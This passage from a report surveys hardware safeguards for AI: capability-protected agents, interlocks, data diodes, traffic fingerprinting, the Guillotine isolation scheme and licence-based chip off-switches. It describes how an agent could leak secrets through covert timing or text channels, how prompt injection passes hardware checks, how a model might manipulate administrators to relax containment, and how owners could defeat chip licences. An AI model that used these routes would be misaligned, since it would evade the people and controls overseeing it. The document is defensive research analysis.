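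Fiedler and colleagues also proved four security properties on three of the chips. One concerns a Xilinx chip that can lock the security settings of its DMA controllers until the next restart. Once the right settings are locked, a region of memory stays isolated even if the Secure software that manages DMA has bugs. Without the lock, a mistake in that software could give Non-secure programs control of a Secure DMA channel.

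These proofs apply to models of the chips. They assume that the manual is accurate, that the researchers transcribed it correctly, and that the parts they left out do not affect security. Manuals can be wrong, and one proof for the Pico 2 relies on how the chip behaved in a test, which contradicted the manual. That proof also assumes that the second processor core is switched off. The models treat each memory request as finished before the next one starts, but real chips handle many at once.

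### An AI agent on a protected processor

Suppose the pump company runs its reader agent on a server with CHERI capabilities. The agent software gets a capability for reading the model's weights, one for a working area, and one for a mailbox that leads to the role gate. It gets no capability for the memory that holds the role code. Software usually controls devices through special memory addresses, so the company can also stop the agent from controlling the pump motor by withholding the capability for its addresses.

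An attacker then sends the agent a malformed document that exploits a bug in the software for opening files. On an ordinary processor, the bug might let the attacker overwrite other parts of the program's memory and take over the program. On this one, the bug can affect only memory that the agent software's capabilities cover. The damage is smaller still if the company runs the file-opening code with capabilities for only the document and an output area. Even complete control of that code would then not give the attacker access to the role code.

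Large models usually run on graphics processors or similar accelerators, which read and write memory themselves, so the main processor's capabilities do not restrict them. The company would also need a correctly configured check on the accelerator's own memory requests. Fiedler and colleagues showed that this is possible for a much simpler device by proving that software can use the ThunderX-1's compression engine without letting it change unrelated data. However, their model allowed the engine only one channel and greatly simplified the unit that translates its memory addresses.

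With all of this in place, the company would have good reason to believe that the agent can't reach memory or devices outside its permissions. But the processor checks only that the agent is allowed to write to the mailbox's address, not what the message contains, so any message that fits will pass. If the agent is allowed to read the confidential pump settings and send summaries to a contractor, it can put the settings in a summary. It can also falsely tell the site engineer that a valve needs closing, and the engineer, who has the authority to close it, might do so.

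Prompt injection can succeed without breaking any of these rules. The planted sentence in the maintenance report is data the agent is allowed to read. The agent software processes it with its approved code, so CASU would detect no foreign code and no change to the program. Attestation of the software and the model's weights would also produce the expected result, because the attack changes neither.

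## Interlocks and one-way links already in service

Hospitals, factories and power stations use devices that are simpler than a processor's access rules and don't examine messages. An interlock prevents a machine from doing something unless a physical condition holds, such as a door being closed. A one-way link carries data from one network to another with no path back.

### What the Therac-25 lost

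The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a strong electron beam at a metal target. For electron treatment, a turntable moved the target out of the way, and the machine used a beam about 100 times weaker. The dangerous combination is a strong beam with no target in place. In the notation of the pump gate, a rule against it needs two input wires:

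allow_beam = (not strong_beam) or target_in_place.

AECL's Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but on the later Therac-25, AECL relied mainly on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, and at least three of them died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

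In Texas in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed edits that the operator finished within that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The patient was prescribed 180 rads and received a dose later estimated at 16,500 to 25,000.

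An accident in Washington state in January 1987 had a different cause. The software checked the turntable's position only when a one-byte variable was not zero. A set-up routine added 1 to that variable on every pass, so it wrapped round to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments, and the software skipped the check.

The best evidence for the interlocks comes from the older Therac-20. A physicist at the University of Chicago found that its software had the same editing fault that killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked the hardware protection. Students at the university had been triggering the fault, but because the Therac-20 had that protection, it had only blown fuses.

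This compares only two models, and Leveson and Turner warned against blaming the accidents on a single cause. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, and the company was slow to believe that overdoses were possible. The interlocks may even have contributed indirectly, because they hid the fault on the Therac-20 and AECL reused some of that machine's software in the Therac-25.

### Simple enough to test completely

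Reactor protection systems usually have several identical channels, so that one can fail without harm. But a design mistake is present in every channel and can make them all fail together, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a common-cause failure. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) tells NRC staff how to review a plant's defences against such failures in digital systems.

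The guidance treats most digital systems as too complex to test fully, apart from a few with relatively simple designs. A plant owner therefore normally has to show that a hidden design defect would not lead to unacceptable harm. One way to do this is to provide a second system that works differently and is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

If engineers can test a device with every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states, and check every output, no untested case remains that could contain a design defect. Reviewers can then stop considering failures caused by such defects. The pump gate, with 256 rows and no internal states, is well suited to this kind of testing. A device that measures a temperature or pressure is harder to test completely, because a continuous signal has no finite list of values.

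This credit covers only hidden design defects. Random failures, such as a transistor burning out, come under separate rules. As with the pump gate's policy, testing can't reveal a mistake in the requirements, such as a shutdown temperature set too high. The NRC lists identical requirements among the possible sources of common-cause failure.

A check built from logic gates isn't automatically exempt from this review, because the guidance defines "software" to include firmware and the logic in devices programmed with a hardware description language, such as FPGAs. A designer can make mistakes in such a language much as in any other, even if the finished chip never executes an instruction.

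In a nuclear plant, failing closed can also be unsafe. The guidance covers both safety systems that don't act when they should and those that act when they shouldn't. For the pump company's agent, blocking a command is nearly always the safe choice, but if the pump cools a reactor, a gate that blocks everything when it loses power could block the command to start cooling.

### Which command reaches the pump

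Ordinary control equipment and a safety system may both be able to operate the same pump or valve. If one sends "stop" while the other sends "start", something has to choose. The NRC's *DI&C-ISG-04* (2007) calls this choice command prioritization. For a cooling pump that is safe when running, the logic can be as simple as

run = safety_start or normal_run.

If safety_start is 1, the pump runs regardless of the signal on normal_run. An AI agent controlling the normal_run wire could start and stop the pump in normal operation, but even an untrustworthy agent could not stop it while the safety system was signalling for cooling.

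The gate doesn't prevent the agent from running the pump when it should be off. It also returns control to the agent as soon as the safety signal disappears. If a faulty sensor might make that signal flicker, the designer can add a stored bit that keeps the pump running until an authorised person resets it, but must then protect that memory.

The NRC's rules for these devices give priority to safety commands that put equipment into its safe state. They also call for tests of every combination of inputs, and of every sequence of inputs if the device has memory. An applicant who finds it impractical to test every sequence must justify what the tests leave out. The NRC has since closed the 2007 document and moved its guidance into a regulatory guide. Westinghouse sells one such device, the Component Interface Module, which lets safety and ordinary control systems share the same equipment (Nuclear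 Plant Journal, 2019).

The 2007 document also describes a one-gate check on the computers that engineers use to change safety settings. Such a computer must be unable to make changes in more than one safety division, or redundant group of equipment, at a time. The plant can enforce this by unplugging a cable or with a key switch. In the second case, the switch can feed one input of an AND gate and the computer's data the other:

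output = key and data.

With the key at 0, the output is 0 whatever the computer sends. The gate must not contain software or firmware, and the NRC does not accept a disconnection that relies on software. With the key at 1, the gate passes everything the computer sends, including a wrong setting. The plant then depends on the person with the key and on whatever controls the computer.

### An interlock on a programmable chip

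*On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System for the European GateMate FPGA* (Burtsev, Passaretti and colleagues, 2026) presents an interlock design for MRI scanners, which need constant monitoring of values such as voltages and temperatures. Software normally does the monitoring, and separate hardware handles emergency shutdowns. Long-running software tends to degrade and need restarts, which usually take minutes.

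The design puts both jobs on one inexpensive FPGA. The chip compares each reading with a threshold that engineers set when they generate the circuit. If any reading is too high, combinational logic sends a shutdown signal. The chip also sorts readings by priority and passes them on. Software on a Linux computer collects new values every ten seconds, then stores and displays them.

| Event | Time |
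|---|---|
| Shutdown signal, best case | 25 nanoseconds |
| Shutdown signal when the reading arrives over Ethernet | About 3 microseconds |
| Complete reload of the chip's configuration | 40.48 milliseconds |

The 25 nanoseconds are one tick of the chip's 40 MHz clock. The times do not include how long the scanner would take to shut down. Burtsev and colleagues tested a prototype with artificial readings and have not yet reported results from a working scanner.

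Reloading the chip is the restart that keeps the system dependable over the years, so it needs to be fast. But a reload takes 40.48 milliseconds, or about 1.6 million clock ticks, and the chip can't compare anything during that time. The scanner has to be in a safe state during a reload or go without this protection. The shutdown signal is a 1, so the installer also needs to make sure a dead chip or a broken wire doesn't leave the scanner running. Many industrial interlocks avoid this problem by sending a constant "healthy" signal and stopping the machine when it disappears.

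The chip loads its thresholds from rewritable flash memory, so, as with the FPGA gates proposed for AI systems, trusting it means trusting whoever can change its configuration. The design also conflicts with the NRC's advice to keep a safety system as simple as possible and to run anything unnecessary for safety elsewhere. Burtsev and colleagues combine shutdown and monitoring because separate systems make it harder to match a shutdown with the readings that led to it. The shutdown logic is only a small set of comparisons, but anyone verifying it must also show that the monitoring circuits around it can't interfere.

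### Voltages, positions and directions

Interlocks work because their designers translate a hazard into conditions that sensors can measure. To prevent a radiation overdose, an interlock checks whether the beam is strong while the target is out of position, and a voltage on a wire can signal each condition. To prevent a scanner from damaging itself, an interlock checks whether a temperature is above its limit. The circuit therefore doesn't need information about what the operator wanted or why the software sent its command.

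The physical condition that an interlock checks covers only part of the hazard. An interlock on the turntable would not detect a wrong dose prescribed by a doctor, and a temperature limit gives no protection if the sensor is stuck at a normal reading. Many harmful actions by an AI agent have no corresponding physical condition to check. A misleading summary of a maintenance report can have the same length, format and destination as an accurate one, so an interlock could not distinguish them by measuring a voltage.

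The direction data travels is easy to control physically. In an ordinary optical link, each end has a light source and a light detector, and two fibres carry the traffic, one each way. A data diode has only a source at the sending end, only a detector at the receiving end, and one fibre between them. Even an attacker who controls every computer on the receiving side can't send anything back through the link, because the sending side has no detector.

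A data diode lets nothing travel back, whoever sends it and whatever it contains. It therefore needs no policy engine, the component that looks up whether a request is allowed. It also doesn't need to decode text, store history or rely on a role code that could be forged.

The pump company could use a diode to send pressure readings from the plant to an office server where its reader agent runs. If the diode is the only connection between the plant and the server, no planted instruction can make the agent change the pump settings. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists a one-way hardware device as one acceptable way to keep outsiders from reaching safety systems electronically.

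A diode pointing the other way would protect secrets instead. Data could enter a sealed room where an agent works, but the agent could not send anything out through the link. Instructions planted in the data could still get in, and someone would have to carry the agent's results out by another route.

### What certification covers and what a diode costs

Some data diodes are certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, obtained a certificate for its diode at EAL7, the highest assurance level, which requires a formal description of the design and extensive testing that few products are simple enough to undergo. Such a certificate is evidence that the evaluated hardware passes data in one direction only, but it doesn't cover whether the buyer installed the diode the right way round or whether someone has connected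 the two networks with another cable.

The main drawback of a diode is that the receiver cannot acknowledge the data. Most internet software uses a protocol called TCP, in which the two computers exchange messages before any data moves and the receiver then confirms what has arrived. TCP cannot work through a diode, so installations normally have a proxy computer at each end. The first proxy accepts a file over TCP, sends the confirmations itself and transmits the contents through the diode. The second reassembles the file and delivers it over a new connection.

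The first proxy's confirmation only means that it has received the file. If data gets lost in the diode, the sending side can't detect the loss. The first proxy can compensate by sending extra data, such as blocks A and B followed by a third block, A xor B. If any one of the three goes missing, the second proxy can compute it from the other two. This adds 50% to the traffic, and the file is still incomplete if two of the three are lost.

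Without a return path, the agent in the office also can't request a particular reading from the plant, so the plant has to send everything the agent might need.

A return wire that carried only acknowledgements would make the link more reliable, but the link would no longer be one-way. Malware on the receiving side could signal 0 or 1 by sending each acknowledgement promptly or slightly late. At 1,000 acknowledgements a second, it could leak almost 11 megabytes a day.

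### Leaks in the permitted direction

A diode doesn't stop secrets from travelling in the permitted direction. Lampson analysed this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner.

A program can still leak information when its files and messages are closed off. Its owner may be entitled to a bill, for example, and the program could hide information in the amount or the wording. Lampson called this a legitimate channel. He used "covert channel" for one that was not intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the computer's load. The program could compute heavily to signal 1 and sit idle to signal 0, and another program could read the signal by measuring how fast its own work ran.

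An agent allowed to send one status report a minute through a diode could leak data by sending each report either early or late in its minute, even if the contents of every report were harmless. This would leak one bit a minute, or 1,440 bits a day, which is enough for five 256-bit encryption keys.

A fixed schedule removes this signal if the component that keeps the schedule is outside the agent's control. The NRC similarly recommends that safety systems communicate by sending the same fields in the same order at regular intervals, whether or not anything has changed. Its aim is predictable behaviour, but the measure also removes many covert channels. The values in the fields can still carry a hidden message, and the only way to prevent that completely is to send nothing the agent can influence.

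### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

An AI service has to send its users text the model has written, so a diode alone can't make it safe. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the traffic so that an auditor can check it later. The proposal is meant for international agreements on AI, where a data centre's operator and its auditor may come from rival countries.

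All traffic into and out of the data centre would pass through a gateway:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that could hide a message, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule.
2. It computes a hash, or digest, of the contents and sends only the hash to the auditor.
3. The operator stores the original data. The auditor can later pick any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared computation really produces it.

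The auditor can check a random sample of the hashes. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record.

The operator will worry that the gateway sends the auditor more than hashes, and the auditor will worry that the operator tampers with the hashes. The proposal uses passive optical splitters, which contain no program, to divide the light in a fibre into two copies. One copy goes to the auditor, and the other shows the operator everything the auditor receives. Isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent the operator from using this tap to interfere with the auditor's copy.

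Some header fields have to be unpredictable, and whoever chose their values could hide messages in them. The operator and the auditor therefore each commit to a random bit before seeing the other's, and the gateway uses the XOR of the two. The result is truly random if either bit is, so neither side can choose it.

Cankaya and colleagues estimated how much a dishonest operator could still leak:

| Remaining channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
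|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 19 bits per window | Fixed number of packets for each connection |
| Small variations in the model's text | Up to 40 million bits a second | Make the model's output exactly reproducible |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Look for suspicious failure rates |

The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry much more information than the number of packets, so the gateway would also put the connections in a fixed order.

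The leak through the model's text is by far the largest on the list. It is a modern version of Lampson's bill, since the secret is hidden in the product that the service exists to deliver. Tiny rounding differences can change which word a model produces, so an auditor who reruns a computation has to tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token, the unit of text that a model produces. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the operator runs the whole data centre at full capacity and controls all of its output.

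Nobody has built the gateway yet. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Their design assumes that data can't leave the building another way, such as through radio signals, power lines or heat. The gateway creates evidence that may expose a bad transmission afterwards, but unlike an interlock, it doesn't stop one.

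### Disconnecting the cables

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a system with six levels of isolation for containing a powerful and possibly malicious AI model. The first three are normal operation with monitoring, tighter restrictions, and a complete block on the model's inputs and outputs. At the fourth level, "offline", the system powers down all its processors and physically disconnects its network and power cables. The fifth level damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the equipment, for example by fire or flooding.

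A disconnected cable isolates a system without a policy engine, but something has to decide when to disconnect it. In Guillotine, the supervising software and an administrators' console exchange regular signals, known as heartbeats, and the system goes offline if either stops receiving them. As in an industrial interlock, the trigger is a missing signal, which is easy to detect. The model might misbehave while the heartbeats continue, so Guillotine relies on a separate detector to notice misbehaviour. Mickens and colleagues treat this detector as a black box, although it is part of the trusted computing base. They sketch several ways to build one and say that the best choice depends on the model.

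The supervising software can tighten the isolation but not relax it, just as software could set the pump gate's stored bit but only a physical key could clear it. Any three of the seven administrators can vote to tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. If the model manipulates four administrators, the other three can still shut it down, but if it manipulates five, it can have the restrictions lifted, and the remaining two are too few to restore them.

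In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, a US think tank, make a broader case for safeguards based on physical limits. They argue that even an AI system far more intelligent than any person would be bound by physics, information theory and the limits of computation. In their example, Alice and Bob want to keep a message secret from an AI adversary. As the adversary becomes more capable, the pair move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and finally use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their argument as a hypothesis and accept that perfect containment may be impossible. They want safeguards that slow an attacker down and make detection more likely.

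*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that human attackers have already defeated many of these safeguards. Its main example is Stuxnet, malware that reached Iranian nuclear equipment even though the equipment was air-gapped (not connected to any network). The commentary adds that people can be tricked into bypassing shielding and encryption, that an attacker may need very little bandwidth, and that upgrading the world's infrastructure could take longer than AI development allows.

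Investigators believe that Stuxnet crossed air gaps on removable drives. That is stronger evidence against how people use air gaps than against physical separation itself, but a safeguard has to work as installed, and the installation includes the people who carry drives across the gap. A data diode would not necessarily have stopped Stuxnet either, because malware can travel in the permitted direction along with legitimate files.

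Both sides see promise in requiring several people to approve a dangerous step. If an AI system has a 10% chance of persuading each of three guards, and their decisions are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of persuading all three. But if the guards have the same training and get the same false information, one argument may persuade them all, and the chance could be close to 10%. Adding more guards of the same kind would do little to help. Nuclear regulators face the same problem, known as common-cause failure, with identical safety channels.

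## Licences and off-switches built into AI chips

If smugglers take a thousand AI chips to a hidden data centre with no internet connection, nobody outside can cut the power or send a command to stop. The chips could still shut down if they needed regular permission to keep working, much as Guillotine goes offline when its heartbeats stop. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of these "dead man's switches" into every AI chip.

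### How a security block works

Petrie calls each switch a security block. It controls a small but essential piece of the chip, such as an adder, or a junction that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. The block keeps a number called the usage allowance and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers up, the allowance is 0, so the adder or junction does nothing.
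2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and stores it. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authority, such as a regulator.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce with a private key. The result is a licence.
4. The block uses the matching public key, which is part of the chip's wiring, to check that the signature is genuine and covers the stored nonce.
5. If the check succeeds, the block adds a set amount to the allowance.
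6. Each operation subtracts 1. When the allowance reaches 0, the adder or junction stops until another licence arrives.

To switch a chip off, the authority stops signing licences and waits for the allowance to run out. Smaller allowances make this faster, but a network failure then stops legitimate users sooner too. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give owners time to restore a broken connection or carry the nonces and licences on a storage device.

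### Why a chip would need thousands of them

Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. About 36,000 of these are in the circuit that checks signatures, which has about 9,000 gates at four transistors per gate. 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100 AI chip.

Petrie wants to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one success. Someone with a stolen chip would have to disable thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits they control. If the thief succeeded with each block 99.9% of the time, the chance of succeeding with all 10,000 would be 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

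This calculation assumes that the thief needs every block and that each attempt is independent, but either assumption could be wrong. A program might avoid the parts of the chip that some blocks control, so Petrie wants auditors to check that several blocks guard every path. A flaw in the shared design could also defeat all the blocks at once (a common-cause failure).

To guard against shared flaws, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip. One kind uses no cryptography. Each block of this kind shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, the nonce selects 50 of them, and the licence must contain their values. After about 100 licences, the owner has seen at most half of the bits. A new nonce then selects about 25 bits the owner doesn't know, which leaves 2²⁵ possible answers. Petrie estimates that trying them all would take about a year at one guess a second. But some nonces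 will happen to select mostly bits the owner already knows. If the owner can get a fresh nonce before each guess, then under the same assumptions a correct guess would take about 1.8 million tries on average, or three weeks.

Redundancy also makes chips less reliable for honest users. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in the "off" position, about 1% of chips would lose an essential circuit.

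### Why an old licence must stop working

Suppose a designer left out the nonce, so that the block accepted any licence with a valid signature:

accept = signature_is_valid(licence).

This check stores no state, so it always gives the same answer to the same licence. The owner could record one licence and present it every day, which is called a replay attack. An expiry date on the licence would help only if the chip had a clock, which is a form of stored state.

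A stored nonce prevents the owner from reusing a licence. Suppose the nonce is 4071. The authority signs it, and the block accepts the licence and replaces 4071 with a new random number, 9238. If the owner presents the old licence again, the block rejects it because the numbers no longer match. The block has to replace the nonce as soon as it accepts the licence. If 4071 stayed in place until the allowance ran out, the owner could keep presenting the same licence and collect another allowance each time.

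O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe an alternative that uses numbered licences. The chip stores the number of the last licence it used and rejects any lower number. (It must also reject an equal number, or the latest licence could be reused.) Each licence works on only one chip. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss clocks, which would stop owners from saving up licences and using them all at once.

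| Method | What the chip must remember | Does a message have to leave the chip? | How an attacker might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nonce | The current nonce | Yes | Make the random numbers repeat |
| Numbered licences | The last number used, even without power | No | Stop the chip from recording the new number |
| Expiry date | The time, even without power | No | Slow down or reset the clock |

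The block can lose its nonce when the power goes off, because it restarts with a new nonce and an allowance of 0, but it must keep the licence number. Petrie's version of the counter would record each licence by permanently changing one bit, so 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licences over five years. Changing a bit takes a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker might disable that supply, so the block should confirm that the bit has changed before adding to the allowance. An attacker might also cut the power during recording, so O'Gara and colleagues would add a capacitor that holds enough charge to finish it.

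Licences that rely on nonces require each chip to send data out, which matters to data centres that try to keep all data inside. Numbered licences could instead enter through a data diode, with nothing travelling back. Sending out 10,000 nonces of 128 bits each would release 160 kilobytes per chip, and Petrie acknowledges that owners may worry about leaks. Encrypted secrets look like random numbers, so an inspector who saw only the nonces couldn't rule out that some of them carried stolen data.

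### A programmable guard on the data path

A security block can only count operations and check signatures. *Part II* of a three-part report for ARIA, a British research funding agency, describes a more ambitious device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Its two main parts are a guarantee processor, which is a small computer that checks how an accelerator (the chip that runs the AI model) is being used, and a secure enclosure that protects the processor and the accelerator from tampering.

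In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor controls. This allows rules that apply to a whole cluster of chips. For example, a developer might promise to use no more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and the guarantee processors could enforce this limit without revealing anything else about the model.

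Operations can be counted twice when work is spread across many chips. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. If each interlock kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne's interlocks instead keep a list with a separate entry for each accelerator and send it with the data. A then receives "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", keeps the higher value for each entry, and gets the right total. A list covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes.

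A developer could try to get around the limit on operations per run by saving a partly trained model and loading it later as if it were new data. The interlock could require an auditor to vouch for outside data, or it could delay loading that data. With a three-month delay and a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, reaching 10²⁷ operations by restarting ten times would take at least 30 months.

To check that an accelerator performs the computations its owner declares, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of them. It needs far more than a few thousand gates for this kind of work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip.

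### Fixed rules and rules that can change

The security block's rule and the public key in its wiring never change, so nobody can substitute another key by mistake or on purpose, and a verifier has only one small circuit to examine. With a 128-bit nonce, that circuit still has far too many possible inputs to test each one. But the fixed wiring also means that nobody can replace the key if something goes wrong. If a thief copied the private key, anyone with the copy could make licences for every chip with the matching public key. If the authority lost every copy of the private key, the chips would stop working permanently.

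A guarantee processor can accept new rules and keys, which helps when attackers find a flaw or governments change an agreement. But anyone who controls the updates also controls the chip, so Petrie and Aarne would require signatures from a minimum number of parties, such as three out of five. The processor would count each party only once, even if it signed several times. The trusted computing base then includes the update program, the stored list of parties, and the start-up process that loads the firmware.

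Updates can also change the list of parties or the number of signatures needed. This raises Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara again, now applied to control of the chip rather than access to a file.

An owner who dislikes a new rule might not install it. Petrie and Aarne would prevent this by combining updates with licences. Each licence would name the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run, so an owner who refused to update could keep using the chip only until the current licence ran out. With three-month licences, a new rule could take up to three months to reach every chip.

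Chip owners also need protection, because an authority might impose excessive restrictions. One option is a permanent set of fallback rules that lets the chip run at reduced speed regardless of later updates. However, if someone found a security flaw in these rules, nobody could repair it without the owner's cooperation.

Flexible rules are also harder to verify. "This circuit adds correctly" has a precise meaning, but "this workload is not reinforcement learning" must be defined before anyone can prove that a program enforces it. A rule based on typical patterns of activity may block legitimate work or allow a disguised forbidden workload. Petrie and Aarne also note that no algorithm can decide every question about a program's behaviour in advance. They favour logging operations as they happen, which avoids this problem but delays the check until the work is under way or finished.

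### What the hardware must withstand

Both proposals assume that the chip matches its design and keeps working while its owner attacks it. Most chip security instead protects the owner from somebody else. The table lists the main assumptions and the protections that the proposals suggest.

| Assumption | Proposed protection | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has hidden a harmful circuit in the chip | Publish and audit the design; take sample chips apart and compare them with it | Whether inspectors would recognise a small change |
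| Induced faults can't skip the check | Many separate blocks, random timing, fault detectors | How often attacks on real blocks succeed |
| Attackers can't read or alter the circuits | Security circuits packed among essential ones; an enclosure | The cost per chip for a government attacker |
| Nonces don't repeat | Combine several sources of randomness | How the sources behave under attack |
| Nobody steals or destroys the signing keys | Several keyholders, secure storage, backups | Whether rival parties would agree on the keyholders |

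A hardware Trojan is a harmful circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. It might open every security block when it receives a secret signal, which ordinary tests would be unlikely to send. If 1% of chips contained a Trojan, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected chip, but inspectors would still have to find the Trojan in it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that denser chips make it harder for attackers to locate the security circuits, but also harder for inspectors to find Trojans. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same rules on guarantee processors from three manufacturers and taking a majority vote, so that a Trojan in one processor couldn't determine the result.

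Fault attacks disturb a circuit at the moment of a decision, for example with a sudden voltage change or a laser pulse, so that a failed check counts as a success. Such attacks are unreliable, so having many blocks helps. Petrie also proposes that each block run its check at a random time, so that one pulse couldn't hit them all at the right moment, and that the allowance be reset if a detector picks up a disturbance.

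Probing is less of a threat to Petrie's main design than to most secure chips, because the block holds only a public key, which is not secret. Attackers could still try to rewire the block, but Petrie argues that the features on the latest chips are too small for most circuit-editing tools and that an attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip.

A flexHEG enclosure would make the chip harder to reach. A simple version only shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A stronger version has sensors that detect a breach and permanently disable the accelerator, for instance with a surge of voltage. The sensors need a battery to keep working when the device is unplugged. The enclosure also has to let out the heat from a chip that can use 1,200 watts, so it can't simply be a sealed box.

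Secure enclosures already protect some devices that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under a US government standard and knew of no public break of any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. They still think government attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. O'Gara and colleagues say engineers have not yet extensively tested existing protections on the high-performance chips used for AI training.

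With a good random number generator, a repeated 128-bit nonce is practically impossible. Even after 36 trillion licences, Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one at about 1 in 10²⁵. But if an attacker could limit a block's generator to 65,536 different outputs, repeats would be much more likely. After a year of daily licences, the owner would have 365 old ones for that block, and it would take about 180 new nonces, on average, to find a match. Petrie proposes combining several random sources with XOR, as Cankaya and colleagues' gateway does. This defence works only if the sources are independent.

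Anyone who stole the private key could issue licences that every block would accept as genuine, and no improvement to the chip could prevent this. Petrie proposes splitting the power to sign among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips. Splitting the power makes theft harder but gives each party more opportunity to obstruct. If there are three parties and all must sign, any one of them can shut down the chips by refusing.

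Petrie's paper analyses these attacks but reports no tests on a built security block. Its case for redundancy is plausible, but the size of the benefit depends on how often attacks on single blocks succeed, which only experiments can measure.

### From designs to working chips

Some of the techniques are already in commercial use. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its server processors, and many computers check a manufacturer's signature on their firmware before they start. These products show that chips can check licences, but they were not designed to withstand an owner who might spend a billion dollars on breaking them, the kind of attacker Petrie considers.

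By April 2025, FlexHEG had an early prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail. Power use can help reveal what kind of work a chip is doing, but controlling the chip's data requires much more than measuring power. Petrie and Aarne wanted the full system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. In August 2026, a paper on licensing AI agents still described this family of hardware as at the prototype stage.

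Public money has paid for some of the early work, including the flexHEG reports for ARIA. IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal for a larger programme, written by someone who also worked on those reports. The programme would cost around $30 million over three years and produce a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions. Chip companies would then develop it further. According to the proposal, companies are unlikely to build the technology in time without public support.

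Deployment would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chip makers would need one to four years to add such hardware to all the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chip makers began in late 2026, the changeover would be complete between about mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne thought that replacing a separate part, such as the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre, might take only two to four years if the new part was easy to fit.

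Political resistance could also prevent the adoption of a device that works. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave government agencies a way to listen in. It was never widely adopted because of concerns about privacy and weaknesses in the technology. O'Gara and colleagues take this as a warning that hardware for monitoring AI needs strong protections against government abuse. IFP's proposal calls for an open design that outside experts can inspect.

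### Counting operations and judging harm

A licence can limit how much computing an AI agent gets. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the people an agent affects decide on that limit together. Supporters and objectors contribute units of a special currency. The model takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots on each side, and squares each total. Five supporters who give 4 units each therefore score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 scores 6² = 36. The supporters win although they give less in total, because there are more of them.

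If their lead is big enough, the agent receives a signed licence that specifies the model, its computing budget and when it may run. The hardware stops the agent when the budget or the time runs out. A separate safety limit caps the budget, however much support the agent has.

In Chandra and colleagues' model, hardware can provide evidence of which model ran, for how long and how much computing it used, but it can't establish whether the result harmed anyone. That judgement takes an audit or a court-like process in which people can challenge a finding and appeal. If a finding of harm survives, the company that deployed the agent forfeits a deposit to the people harmed.

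The meter also has to be where it can count the relevant activity directly. Chandra and colleagues say that hardware could count operations, tokens, running time and tool calls. An AI chip can count its own operations and clock cycles, but it would have to rely on the host computer's software to count tool calls, as BRIK64's coprocessor would.

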